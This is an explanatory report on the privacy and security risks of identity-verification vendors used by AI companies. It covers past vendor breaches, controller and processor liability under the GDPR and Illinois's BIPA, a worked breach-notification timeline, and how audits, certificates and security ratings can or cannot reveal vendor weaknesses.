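The concern also depends on which government wants the data. Anthropic already reviews its highest-tier applications with the US government, so those applicants have little left to hide from it. They may have much more to fear from a foreign state that could demand their data from a vendor, subcontractor or employee in that state's territory.

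### Stolen documents and the checks themselves

People already sell false documents that get past identity checks, so part of the risk to those checks has been observed. In August 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico announced in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* that it had shut down the websites of VerifTools, which offered counterfeit licences for all 50 US states for as little as nine dollars. The FBI linked the business to about $6.4 million in proceeds. That would be about 700,000 documents at nine dollars each, but the real number was probably lower because some must have cost more.

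It is plausible that someone will use an identity stolen from one vendor to pass an AI company's check, perhaps at the same vendor. There is no public case of this yet, and one would be hard to spot because a successful impostor looks like an ordinary verified user. A leaked archive is also less useful to an impostor than its size suggests if they can already buy a false licence for nine dollars.

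A shared vendor has one advantage. If someone steals documents from it, it can flag them for all its clients at once, whereas ten separate companies would have to share lists with one another. This only works if the vendor can tell which documents the thief took, which IDScan may not be able to do.

### When the vendor goes down

An attack on a shared supplier can also cut people off from a service. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 halted insurance claims and pharmacy processing across the United States for weeks, because one company handled a large share of the country's health transactions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts the number of people whose data was affected at about 190 million and the ransom at $22 million.

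For AI services, a long outage at an identity vendor is plausible but would do less damage. Most people who have already verified would keep their access, because the AI company stores the result. The outage would block people who have not finished verifying. Claude users who must verify to restore a flagged account could not do so, and adults whom ChatGPT has mistaken for teenagers would keep the teen restrictions. Daybreak Blue users whose security setup lapses would also lose access, since they must verify again.

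An outage of a few hours would matter little, because Anthropic takes up to two days to decide even on applications for its lowest cyber tier. One lasting several weeks would be much worse for a company that was under attack and needed looser safeguards to investigate.

An AI company might also cause an outage itself by dropping a vendor after a breach. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel after the 2025 breach, and it could do so quickly because its website works without analytics. If it needed to drop an identity vendor just as quickly, it would have to suspend the checks, let people through without them, or switch to another vendor. OpenAI already uses Stripe for some age checks in Italy, and Anthropic reportedly uses Yoti for proof of age, so both have a second vendor, though not for every kind of check.

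A backup vendor does not need to hold a second copy of everyone's documents. The AI company can agree on the contract and test the software in advance, then send users to the backup only if the main vendor fails. It would also have to check what the two vendors share, because an outage at a cloud service they both use could take down both.

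## Who is legally responsible when a vendor loses identity records?

In Europe, an AI company remains responsible for its users' identity records after it hires a vendor to check them, and the vendor has duties of its own. In the United States, responsibility depends much more on the state where the victim lives, the contract between the two companies and what the victim can prove in court.

### Who is the controller?

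The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives controllers and processors different duties. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to tell the two apart in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). A company's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. The controller has to decide the essentials, such as which data to collect and how long to keep them, but a processor can choose practical details, such as which security software to run.

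Anthropic calls itself the data controller for Claude's identity checks, and the facts support this. It decides which users must verify and what evidence they must provide, and it says it sets the rules for how long the data is kept. The images stay on Persona's systems, but a company can be a controller without having access to the data. By the same reasoning, OpenAI is probably the controller for ChatGPT's age checks, although it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction.

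Persona describes itself as mainly a processor, but in its *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) it accepts the role of controller for some services. These include Persona Wallet, which stores a verified identity for reuse, and Relay, which confirms a single fact about a person, such as their age. Persona is also the controller for people who come to it through certain "partnering customers", including LinkedIn and Indeed. It is therefore the controller of a LinkedIn user's passport photo but a processor of a Claude user's.

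Under Article 28(10), a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes the controller for that use, and regulators can penalise it for exceeding its instructions. A vendor that trained its own face-matching model on clients' passport photos without their permission would be a clear example. Persona says it uses no personal data for training.

Fraud detection is harder to classify. Entrust's Known Faces compares a selfie only with earlier selfies from the same client, so Entrust is acting for that client. A vendor that compared each selfie with those from all its clients to improve its product would also be acting for itself, and would probably be a controller for the comparison. Anthropic limits its vendors to verification and fraud prevention, but has not said publicly whether that includes preventing fraud against a vendor's other clients.

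A vendor's default settings can also make it unclear whether it is a controller or a processor. In one EDPB example, a company hires a taxi service to drive its staff, and the service is a controller because it decides for itself what data to collect and how long to keep it. Krebs reported that IDScan's clients on the cheapest plan could not change how long VeriScan kept their scans. A European vendor that fixed the retention period this way would look like a controller too, at least for storage.

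### The contract and the subcontractors

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between controller and processor. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, help the controller handle breaches, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The EDPB expects the contract to spell out how the processor will do this, instead of repeating the regulation. If there is no contract, regulators can fine both companies.

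The controller may hire only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of security, and must keep checking them for as long as the arrangement lasts. The parties also shouldn't agree to audit fees so high that the controller never uses its right to inspect.

A vendor's standard terms don't excuse the client. In another of the EDPB's examples, a municipality that uses a cloud service for its schools has to make sure that the provider follows its instructions on storage and deletion, whatever the standard product does. An AI company that never asked Persona to turn on organisation-wide automatic deletion could not blame the default if a regulator objected to old passport images being kept.

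A vendor also needs its client's written authorisation before it hires a sub-processor. If the contract requires specific authorisation, the client's silence after a request counts as refusal. If the contract gives general authorisation, the vendor tells the client about each new sub-processor, and silence counts as consent. The vendor must hold its sub-processors to substantially the same obligations it has to the client, and it is liable to the client if one of them fails to meet them.

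Denmark's regulator asked how far down this chain a controller has to look, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). Controllers need the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, according to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion*. They also have to check that every company in the chain can meet the GDPR's requirements, however low the risk, but IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains* (2024) notes that the depth of the check may vary with the risk. Controllers don't have to read every subcontract but decide case by case whether they need to, as Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation of key GDPR concepts* explains. Passport images and face templates are high-risk data, so a regulator would expect an AI company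 to check the chain closely.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both on Persona's list of optional sub-processors. If OpenAI's checks used Anthropic's models to extract data, Anthropic would process the passports of OpenAI's users as a sub-processor, and OpenAI would have to check Anthropic's security. Neither company has said whether its own checks use this kind of extraction.

### Security and the 72-hour deadline

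Article 32 requires both the controller and the processor to protect the data with security appropriate to the risk, for example by encrypting it and testing their defences regularly. A breach does not in itself prove that either broke this rule.

Article 33 requires the controller to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The processor has to tell the controller "without undue delay", but with no fixed number of hours. Under the EDPB's guidance on breach notification, a controller normally becomes aware when its processor informs it, so the vendor's delay comes on top of the 72 hours. Sumsub took 11 days to tell its clients about its intrusion, and Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the affected dataset. A client can limit this delay by writing a deadline, such as 24 hours, into the contract.

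Sub-processors can also add delay, because they normally report to the vendor, which then reports to the client. The EDPB accepts direct notice from the sub-processor to the client if all three agree and the vendor gets a copy.

The controller must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to if the thief can't read the stolen data, for example because the data was encrypted and the thief has no key. Persona says it can't read the encrypted data in a user's Wallet, so the controller might not have to notify users if only that data were stolen. Records that a vendor's staff can open are less protected, because an intruder who takes over a staff account can open them too.

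### Extra conditions for face templates

The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category when a company uses it to identify someone, and Article 9 bans processing it unless an exception applies. For an AI service, the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent, which must be freely given. If Tanya Chib is right that refusing Anthropic's check puts users at a disadvantage, and a court agreed that this made their consent invalid, the face matching would have been unlawful even without a breach.

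A photograph counts as biometric data only once software processes it to identify a person. The law therefore protects a face template more strictly than a selfie, even though a thief can compute a template from a stolen selfie.

### Fines on clients and vendors

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. Breaking the rules on contracts, security or notification can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaking the basic principles of data protection, or the conditions in Article 9, can cost up to €20 million or 4%. SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* (2023) explains that regulators calculate the maximum from the turnover of the whole corporate group, so moving the checks to a small subsidiary doesn't lower it.

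In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on when a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did. Lithuania's public health centre had asked a company to develop a Covid-19 mobile app. The app became publicly available, but the centre never bought it. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000, but the centre argued that it was not the controller.

In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), case C-683/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a body can be responsible for personal data it never handled itself. The case concerned a Lithuanian public health centre and an app. The centre could be a controller if it had helped to decide why and how the app processed personal data, unless it had expressly objected to the app's release. The court also ruled that regulators can fine a controller for processing that a processor carries out on its behalf, unless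 the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way to which the controller cannot reasonably have consented. A fine also requires intent or negligence.

The ruling leaves an AI company with a defence if its vendor secretly reuses passport photos. The defence is much weaker if the vendor does what the company asked but secures the records badly.

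The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in March 2025 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined a processor for the first time. It fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplied software to the National Health Service, £3.07 million, after first proposing £6.09 million. In August 2022, hackers had got in through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication and taken the data of 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who received care at home.

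In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, down from a planned £45 million, for a breach in March 2023 that affected 6.6 million people. Someone had downloaded a malicious file onto an employee's device. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device, and the hackers copied nearly a terabyte of data. The ICO fined the parent company £8 million and Capita Pension Solutions £6 million. Capita Pension Solutions ran pension schemes as a processor, and the breach affected 325 of its client organisations.

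The two fines show that a vendor cannot rely on its clients to take the blame, but they also suggest that fines don't rise in proportion to the number of victims. Advanced paid about £39 for each person affected and Capita about £2. This comparison is rough because the cases differ in many ways, including the sensitivity of the data. But if very large breaches usually lead to smaller fines per record, fines give vendors the least incentive, per document, to protect the largest archives.

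### Compensation for users

Article 82 lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR claim compensation from the controller or the processor. The controller is liable for damage caused by unlawful processing. The processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible". If both are liable, the user can claim the whole amount from either, and whichever company pays can recover the other's share.

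In case C-340/21, also from 2023, the Court of Justice made such claims easier. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019 and published data on more than six million people. One of those affected sued for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, although the theft alone did not prove it inadequate. The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the damage. The court also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, even if no misuse has happened.

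These rules help people whose passports a vendor has lost, because those people rarely know how the intruder got in, and the companies that have the evidence must explain their security. Individual awards may be small, though. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over the data alone. Losing a passport image along with a matching image of the holder's face might justify more.

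### The EU's proposed changes have not passed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify regulators of a breach, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. They would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both changes in a joint opinion.

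EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Talks cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, according to White (2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On November 17, Turki (2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*) still described the changes as planned, so the 72-hour rule remains in force.

The proposal would also allow companies to use biometric data to confirm a person's identity if the data stays under that person's sole control. The governments added safeguards to this exception, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The exception would suit a check that keeps the face template on the user's phone, but not one that stores it on the vendor's servers, where the user doesn't control it.

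A higher reporting threshold would make little difference to whether vendors must report stolen passport images, because such a theft almost certainly creates a high risk. It would matter more for incidents like Sumsub's, in which the attacker mostly took names. Regulators might never hear about a small leak that points to a larger weakness at a vendor.

### Notice laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but all 50 states have breach notification laws. These typically distinguish a company that owns or licenses personal data from one that merely maintains it for someone else. In California and Illinois, for example, a company that maintains the data has to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner has to tell the victims. This resembles the European rule, except that responsibility depends on who owns the data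 instead of who makes decisions about it. An AI company that orders the checks would probably count as the owner and the vendor as the maintainer.

In the Veriff breach, for example, Veriff lost the ID images, but Total Wireless wrote to the customers. IDScan published a notice and reported to state authorities itself. Clients can ask a vendor to do this for them, which makes sense when a breach affects hundreds of businesses that may not know which customers they scanned. A victim may then get a letter from a company they have never heard of.

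Deadlines for notifying victims differ by state. Since January 2026, California has required notice within 30 days of discovery in most cases. Illinois sets no number of days but requires notice without unreasonable delay, and companies must also notify the state's attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 poses a greater legal risk to face-check vendors than any other American law. A company must publish a retention policy and get written consent, which can be electronic, before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. It must also protect the scan with reasonable care. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that victims can sue over a violation of their rights under the law without showing that they lost money.

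Damages under BIPA are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). Damages per person could once be much larger, because the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, the defendant, estimated that the case could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law in 2024, so a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way now owes damages only once.

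A vendor can't avoid BIPA just because the user was its client's customer. In *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), a man sued Onfido, which now belongs to Entrust, after verifying his identity with it to use the online marketplace OfferUp. Onfido argued that the law doesn't cover scans made from photographs because it excludes photographs themselves, but a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the claim.

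An AI company could be liable alongside its vendor. Anthropic's privacy policy lists face templates among the data it may collect, and Anthropic can open verification records on Persona's platform. A court might treat that access as possession, even if the files never reach Anthropic's servers. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) exempts banks because federal law already regulates how they handle customer data, but it doesn't exempt AI companies. A vendor can therefore face BIPA claims over an AI user's selfie but not over a bank customer's.

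Under BIPA, a company isn't automatically liable for the theft of face scans if it collected them with proper consent and protected them with reasonable care. BIPA also provides no damages for a stolen licence image if nobody made a face scan, as may be true of many IDScan victims.

### Class actions and contracts

Most Americans whose documents a vendor loses have to rely on general claims such as negligence. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone is not enough for a damages claim. In Europe, a well-founded fear of future harm may be enough. Victims of the IDScan theft have a stronger argument than most, because someone offered their licences for sale. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Virginia let two people sue an insurer because their licence numbers had appeared on the dark web, but refused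 others whose numbers had not. That ruling does not bind the Louisiana court hearing the IDScan cases.

Plaintiffs in recent breach lawsuits don't always sue only the vendor. The proposed class action over the Veriff breach names both Veriff and the Verizon company behind Total Wireless. The IDScan plaintiffs blame the vendor's security, although they gave their licences to other businesses.

Victims may find it harder to sue Persona as a group because its privacy policy for people who verify through its clients includes a class action waiver for US residents. The waiver extends to disputes with a client if Persona could be liable for them, directly or indirectly. Anthropic might therefore argue that a Claude user in Illinois gave up the right to join a class action against it by completing a check with Persona. Whether a court would accept this argument depends largely on how clearly the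 user was told about the waiver and agreed to it. BIPA lets winning plaintiffs recover their legal fees, so individual claims can still be worth bringing.

The AI company and the vendor usually divide the cost of a breach by contract. The vendor may promise to reimburse the AI company, but vendors commonly cap the amount, for example at a year's fees. None of the contracts between AI companies and their identity vendors is public, so users cannot tell which company would pay.

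### A worked example

Suppose an AI company with a subsidiary in Ireland uses a vendor to verify 200,000 users in the EU and 10,000 in Illinois. An intruder copies the users' ID images, selfies and face templates, along with some data from the vendor's own identity wallet service. The contract gives the vendor 24 hours to report a breach. Hour 0 is when the vendor confirms the theft.

| Time | Vendor | AI company |
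|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Shuts out the intruder and preserves the logs. Its own 72-hour deadline starts for the wallet data, because it is the controller for that data. | Does not know yet |
| Hour 24 | Tells the AI company, even if the facts are incomplete | Its 72-hour deadline starts |
| Hours 24 to 72 | Identifies the affected users and documents | Assesses the risk and prepares notices to users |
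| Hour 72 | Deadline to notify a regulator about the wallet data | Continues its assessment |
| Hour 96 | Keeps supplying details | Deadline to notify the Irish regulator, with further details to follow if necessary |
| As soon as possible | Tells wallet users if they face a high risk | Tells EU users about the high risk. Notifies Illinois users and, no later than that, the state's attorney general |

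The AI company shouldn't wait until hour 96 to warn its users, because the law requires it to warn them without undue delay and thieves can use a passport image immediately. If the EU's proposed change passes, the AI company's deadline for notifying the regulator will move to hour 120. If the vendor had taken 11 days to report the theft, as Sumsub did, the AI company's current deadline would fall 14 days after the vendor discovered it. The AI company could still meet that deadline, but the vendor would probably have broken its own duty to report without undue delay.

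In the EU, regulators could then fine the vendor for poor security, and the AI company for poor supervision or for the vendor's processing on its behalf. If every EU user won €100 in compensation, the total would be €20 million. Users could claim all of it from the AI company unless the company proved that it was in no way responsible. If a court found the vendor 80% responsible, the AI company could recover €16 million from the vendor.

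In Illinois, the 10,000 users could claim a total of $10 million if one of the companies negligently violated BIPA, or $50 million if the violation was reckless. If both companies had obtained consent and taken reasonable care, the BIPA claims would probably fail, leaving the users with weaker claims.

The contract might limit the AI company's recovery to far less than its losses. If the vendor charged $1.50 per check, its fees for all 210,000 users would be $315,000. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor's payment would cover about 3% of a $10 million BIPA settlement. The cap might also limit what the AI company can recover in Europe, but it wouldn't reduce what the users can claim. A vendor with ten such clients could face all their claims at once and go bankrupt, so the AI company may recover little after a very large breach even if the contract has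 no cap.

### Is it ever true that a breach was "not ours"?

Discord described its 2025 incident as "not a breach of Discord", and Total Wireless stressed that its own systems were unaffected. These statements may be accurate about which computers the intruder entered, but they don't determine who, if anyone, is legally responsible to the users.

Discord decided to collect the ID photos, so it was almost certainly the controller for users in the EU. If the attackers did get in through a support agent's account, as they claim, the exceptions in the Lithuanian case would not help Discord much, because an agent whose login is stolen while reviewing appeals is not using the photos for their own purposes. Discord could still avoid a fine by showing that it was not negligent, for example because it had supervised its supplier properly and limited what each agent could see.

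A vendor that blames someone else for a breach has a stronger case if it is a processor. Sumsub blamed a contractor of its client Merkur for making its API tokens public. A processor is not liable for damages if it met its own security duties and followed the controller's instructions, so Sumsub may well be legally right. Its position would be weaker if tokens that gave access to identity records had no sensible limits, because those limits are part of Sumsub's own security.

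IDMerit denies that the exposed records were its own. If one of the outside sources it consults ran the open database for its own purposes, that source would be the controller and would be responsible for the database. IDMerit would still be responsible for how it used the source in its checks.

The phrase has more legal force in the United States, where courts usually make a client pay for negligence only if the client itself was careless. Even there, the client has a duty to notify, which is why Total Wireless had to write to its customers about the intrusion at Veriff.

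## Can vetting a vendor find these weaknesses in advance?

Third-party risk management is the practice of assessing, contracting with, monitoring and leaving suppliers so that their failures do less harm. It could have caught some of the weaknesses behind past identity leaks, such as IDScan's default of keeping every licence scan. But the documents vendors usually offer as proof of security often don't cover the places where leaks began, such as support desks, logging tools and test servers.

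### From choosing a vendor to leaving it

*Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in June 2023 by the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators, describes the whole vetting process. AI companies don't have to follow it, but banks have used vendors for identity checks much longer than AI companies have.

A company first lists its suppliers and sorts them by how much harm each could do. The regulators treat an activity as critical if, for example, its failure could seriously affect customers. An identity vendor's work meets that standard even if the contract is small. The vendor in the earlier worked example earned only $315,000 from checking 210,000 people, so a company that ranked suppliers by cost could easily overlook it.

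Vetting is also the time to ask whether the identity check is necessary. Google staff tried Woodruff and colleagues' risk framework in ten product reviews, where reviewers could recommend changing or cancelling a product.

The next step is due diligence, which means investigating the vendor's security, finances, staff and subcontractors. The regulators warn that a good past relationship can't replace this investigation, which has to fit the specific task. OpenAI used Persona to compare names with sanctions lists before it asked developers for government IDs. A review of the sanctions checks would have revealed little about how Persona stores passport photos. If a vendor refuses to answer, the regulators advise the client to record what is missing, then look for other evidence, add its own controls or consider another vendor.

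The client can then use the contract to turn its findings into duties for the vendor. The regulators suggest terms on audits and new subcontractors, similar to those European law requires. They also advise checking that any cap on the vendor's liability is in proportion to the client's possible losses. A cap of one year's fees would be too low for almost any archive of passports.

Monitoring matters because vendors change after the client signs. A client that inspected Persona in January 2026 could not have found the misconfigured test server, because an engineer set it up in February. The contract can also set how often the two companies rehearse a breach together. For an identity vendor, a useful drill would be to pick one staff login, pretend that someone has stolen it, and test whether the vendor can list within a day every user whose documents the thief could have opened, as it would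 need to do in a real breach.

When the client leaves, the vendor should return or destroy the data. A deletion certificate is only the vendor's signed statement, but the client can test part of it. Before leaving, the client can note the reference numbers of some inquiries, cases and exports, then try to retrieve those records afterwards. This test doesn't cover backups or subcontractors' copies, so the client needs a written deletion date for each.

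### What the usual evidence covers

Vendors typically offer the same few kinds of evidence to all their clients:

| Evidence | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor's own account of its policies and controls | Anything the vendor doesn't know or won't admit |
| SOC 2 report | Whether an auditor found that the controls were sound, usually over several months | Systems outside the audit, and later changes |
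| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the vendor has a working process for managing security risks | Whether a particular server or login is secure |
| Penetration test | Whether testers could break into agreed systems in a limited time | Systems that the vendor left out |
| FedRAMP authorisation | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security requirements, with regular scans afterwards | Services that the vendor runs outside the authorised system |

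Questionnaires are the cheapest of these for the client, but they take the vendor a lot of time. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of software security at small and medium-sized Danish firms, found that large clients in particular require them, and sometimes accept one in place of an audit report. Suppliers have to answer similar but not identical questions from each client. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how clients' question banks fill up with duplicates and inconsistent wording, which makes them slow to adapt to a particular supplier. A client using a general questionnaire might ask whether the vendor encrypts its data, which almost any vendor can truthfully confirm, but not whether its engineers' logs contain links to passport photos.

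SOC 2 reports are more reliable because an outside accountant tests the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Every report must cover security, but the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and defines which system the auditor examines. Rules on deleting data fall mainly under confidentiality and privacy, so an identity vendor could have a clean SOC 2 report even though no auditor has tested whether it deletes passport images on time. To check this, the client needs the full report, including the system description and any exceptions the auditor found, rather than just the logo on the vendor's website.

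An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. It covers how the company manages risk in general. A vendor could document its decision to accept a risk that its clients would reject, and still meet the standard.

### When the auditor's report is the problem

In March 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that helps companies get security certificates, of fabricating the supporting evidence. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group is made up of former customers and found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve blamed standard industry templates.

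Delve's answer could explain a lot of repeated wording, since SOC 2 reports follow a common structure, but it would not explain the more serious allegation. DeepDelver, in *Delve*, alleged that the company supplied evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that the auditors signed off anyway. If this is true, a client could have done all the normal vetting and still relied on a false report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies relying on flawed certificates may themselves be liable. The customers that Inc. names, such as the coding company Lovable, are not identity vendors.

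Even honest auditors have a conflict of interest, because the company they assess usually pays them. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certificates for products, makes this criticism of the laboratories that test the products. But it also found that products certified under stricter requirements tended to have fewer and less severe flaws, for most types of requirement it examined. The certificate need not be the cause, since careful manufacturers may choose stricter certification, but the link is still useful to a client choosing between vendors.

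### Do questionnaires, certificates and ratings predict breaches?

The best evidence that security controls reduce incidents comes from a compulsory government survey in Israel. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed 993 firms that knew about a 2017 government directive on cyber defence. The survey asked which of 20 controls each firm had. Of these firms, 46% had dealt with an attack in the previous 12 months.

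In a simple comparison, firms with more controls reported more attacks. This is misleading because many firms add controls after an attack, and attractive targets tend to buy more protection. To get around this, the study asked whether each firm had fully implemented the directive, which came out at least two years before the attacks. It used the answer as a sign that the firm had been careful before the attacks began.

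With this adjustment, more controls meant fewer incidents. Among the riskiest firms (large, with high revenues, and using e-commerce and cloud services), having all six basic controls cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six were strong passwords, two-factor authentication, prompt updates, supported software, malware detection and encryption. Among large firms with high revenues that used cloud services, having 18 of the 20 controls instead of 13 cut the chance from 81% to 58%.

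These numbers suggest that a client should ask about basic controls, provided that the answers are true. They come from Israeli firms' answers to an official survey, and a vendor trying to win a contract may have more reason to overstate its controls. The estimates also assume that implementing the directive affected incidents only through the controls in the survey. Firms that followed the directive may also have had better-trained staff, who would account for part of the benefit. The survey counted attempted attacks that firms had to handle as well as successful ones, so the figures don't measure how often data was stolen.

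There is less evidence on certificates. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security.

Security ratings have more data behind them. A rating company scans the parts of a firm's network visible from the internet for signs such as outdated software or infected machines, then gives the firm a score. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* compared scores from the rating company Bitsight with breaches reported to the US health department, using 3,528 observations, each covering one hospital in one year. Hospitals with low ratings had a 14% to 33% chance of a breach in a given year. That risk is high, but at least two-thirds of low-rated hospitals had no reported breach in any given year. A low rating is a reason to investigate a vendor,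 but it is not enough by itself to reject one.

Bitsight, which sells the ratings, reports a similar pattern in its own study of more than 27,000 companies and nearly 3,000 breaches. *Risky Business* (2019), which also used Bitsight's data, linked externally visible weaknesses to botnet infections, in which criminals secretly control a company's computers. Such an infection is very different from the theft of a passport archive, though malware on a computer probably captured the AU10TIX login.

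*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) warns that such ratings miss many aspects of a company's internal security and that companies report breaches inconsistently. For an identity vendor, those internal aspects matter most. An outside scan cannot show how many employees can open passport images or whether the vendor deletes them. None of these studies looked specifically at identity vendors, and there are too few known breaches in that industry for a similar statistical test.

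### Which check would have caught each past weakness?

The known causes of past incidents give a more direct test. With hindsight, it is fairly easy to name a check that would have found each weakness, but the standard documents would have missed most of them:

| Weakness | Check that could have found it | Check that would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| IDScan kept every scan by default | Reading its help pages or opening a trial account | ISO 27001 certificate |
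| AU10TIX employee's stolen login was on Telegram | Searching collections of stolen passwords | Questionnaire on password policy |
| Discord's ID photos were in support tickets | Following one appeal from upload to deletion | Audit of the age-check software |
| Sumsub's support staff received a malicious file | Simulated attack on the support desk, and regular review of access logs | Penetration test of the main product |
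| Persona left source maps on a test server | Continuous scans of all its web addresses | Penetration test in January 2026 |
| IDMerit was linked to an open database | Internet scan covering its outside data sources | Questionnaire about IDMerit's own systems |
| Merkur's contractor exposed Sumsub API tokens | Merkur's review of its own contractor | Any review of Sumsub alone |

IDScan's default was the easiest weakness to catch, because the company described it on a public help page. A car rental firm could have found it there without audit rights and considered whether to keep millions of licences.

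The stolen AU10TIX login is the best argument for continuous monitoring. Security firms collect passwords that infostealers have taken, and clients can pay them to watch for a vendor's email addresses. The login was on Telegram for so long that even someone searching every three months would have had several chances to find it. Strong two-factor authentication on every internal system might have made the password useless, but the file containing it also held authentication tokens, which can sometimes let a thief skip the second step.

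Vetting the vendor would not have been enough in the Discord and Merkur cases, because the weak point was on the client's side. An AI company should therefore examine its own side as strictly as the vendor's, including who can open records through the vendor's dashboard.

Nobody outside Veriff and IDScan knows how the intruders got in, so outsiders can't say which vetting check would have stopped the two confirmed thefts of ID images from a vendor, the cases that matter most for an AI company. A client could still have limited both thefts by having the vendor delete images soon after each identity check.

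### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel, the analytics company whose loss of OpenAI users' data made those users targets for phishing, was also a victim of phishing. On November 8, 2025, it detected a "smishing" campaign, in which attackers send fraudulent text messages to trick people into giving up their logins. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company then ended all active sessions, replaced the compromised credentials, reset every employee's password and hired outside investigators. It says the attack affected a "limited number" of customers but does not explain which accounts the attackers took over. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* noted that the company gave no technical details.

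According to OpenAI, Mixpanel discovered the breach on November 9. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it a copy of the stolen dataset on November 25. OpenAI told the public the next day. The data included users' names, contact details, browsers and operating systems, and the websites that had referred them to OpenAI's developer site.

OpenAI doesn't give the date of Mixpanel's first notice, so Mixpanel may have warned it before the 16 days were up. But OpenAI could not check for itself whose data the attacker had taken until it had the dataset. A contract should therefore set one deadline for the first warning and another for the list of affected people.

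OpenAI first announced that the breach affected users of its API. On December 19 it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, those who had submitted help centre tickets or been logged into the developer website. OpenAI says it had notified these people along with everyone else, so the mistake was in the public description. CPO Magazine's *Third-Party Breach Leaks OpenAI's API User Data* had meanwhile reported that ChatGPT users were safe. The correction shows that it can be hard for a company to describe accurately which of its pages send data to which supplier.

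Better vetting of Mixpanel might not have prevented the attack. Asking how its staff signed in would still have been worthwhile, because security keys would probably have stopped attackers who had only passwords and codes. But OpenAI could have reduced the damage, whatever Mixpanel's defences, by not sending it names and email addresses. A company can count visits to a web page using random ID numbers instead. An identity vendor can't work without names, so an AI company has to rely more on the vendor's security and on the vendor deleting the data promptly.

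After dropping Mixpanel, OpenAI began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. These reviews should cover its identity vendors, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the new requirements or how the company will test them.

### Standards, and who supervises the suppliers

NIST has published two documents on what to include in such a review. *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) added a "Govern" function, which makes supplier risk a responsibility of senior management. Its outcomes include ranking suppliers by importance, involving them in incident planning, and planning for the end of the relationship. NIST's Special Publication 800-161 explains in much more detail how to add supplier checks to an organisation's other security controls and how to pass requirements down to subcontractors, which is useful when a vendor like Persona has 17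 of them. Both documents are voluntary for private companies, and NIST doesn't check whether companies follow them.

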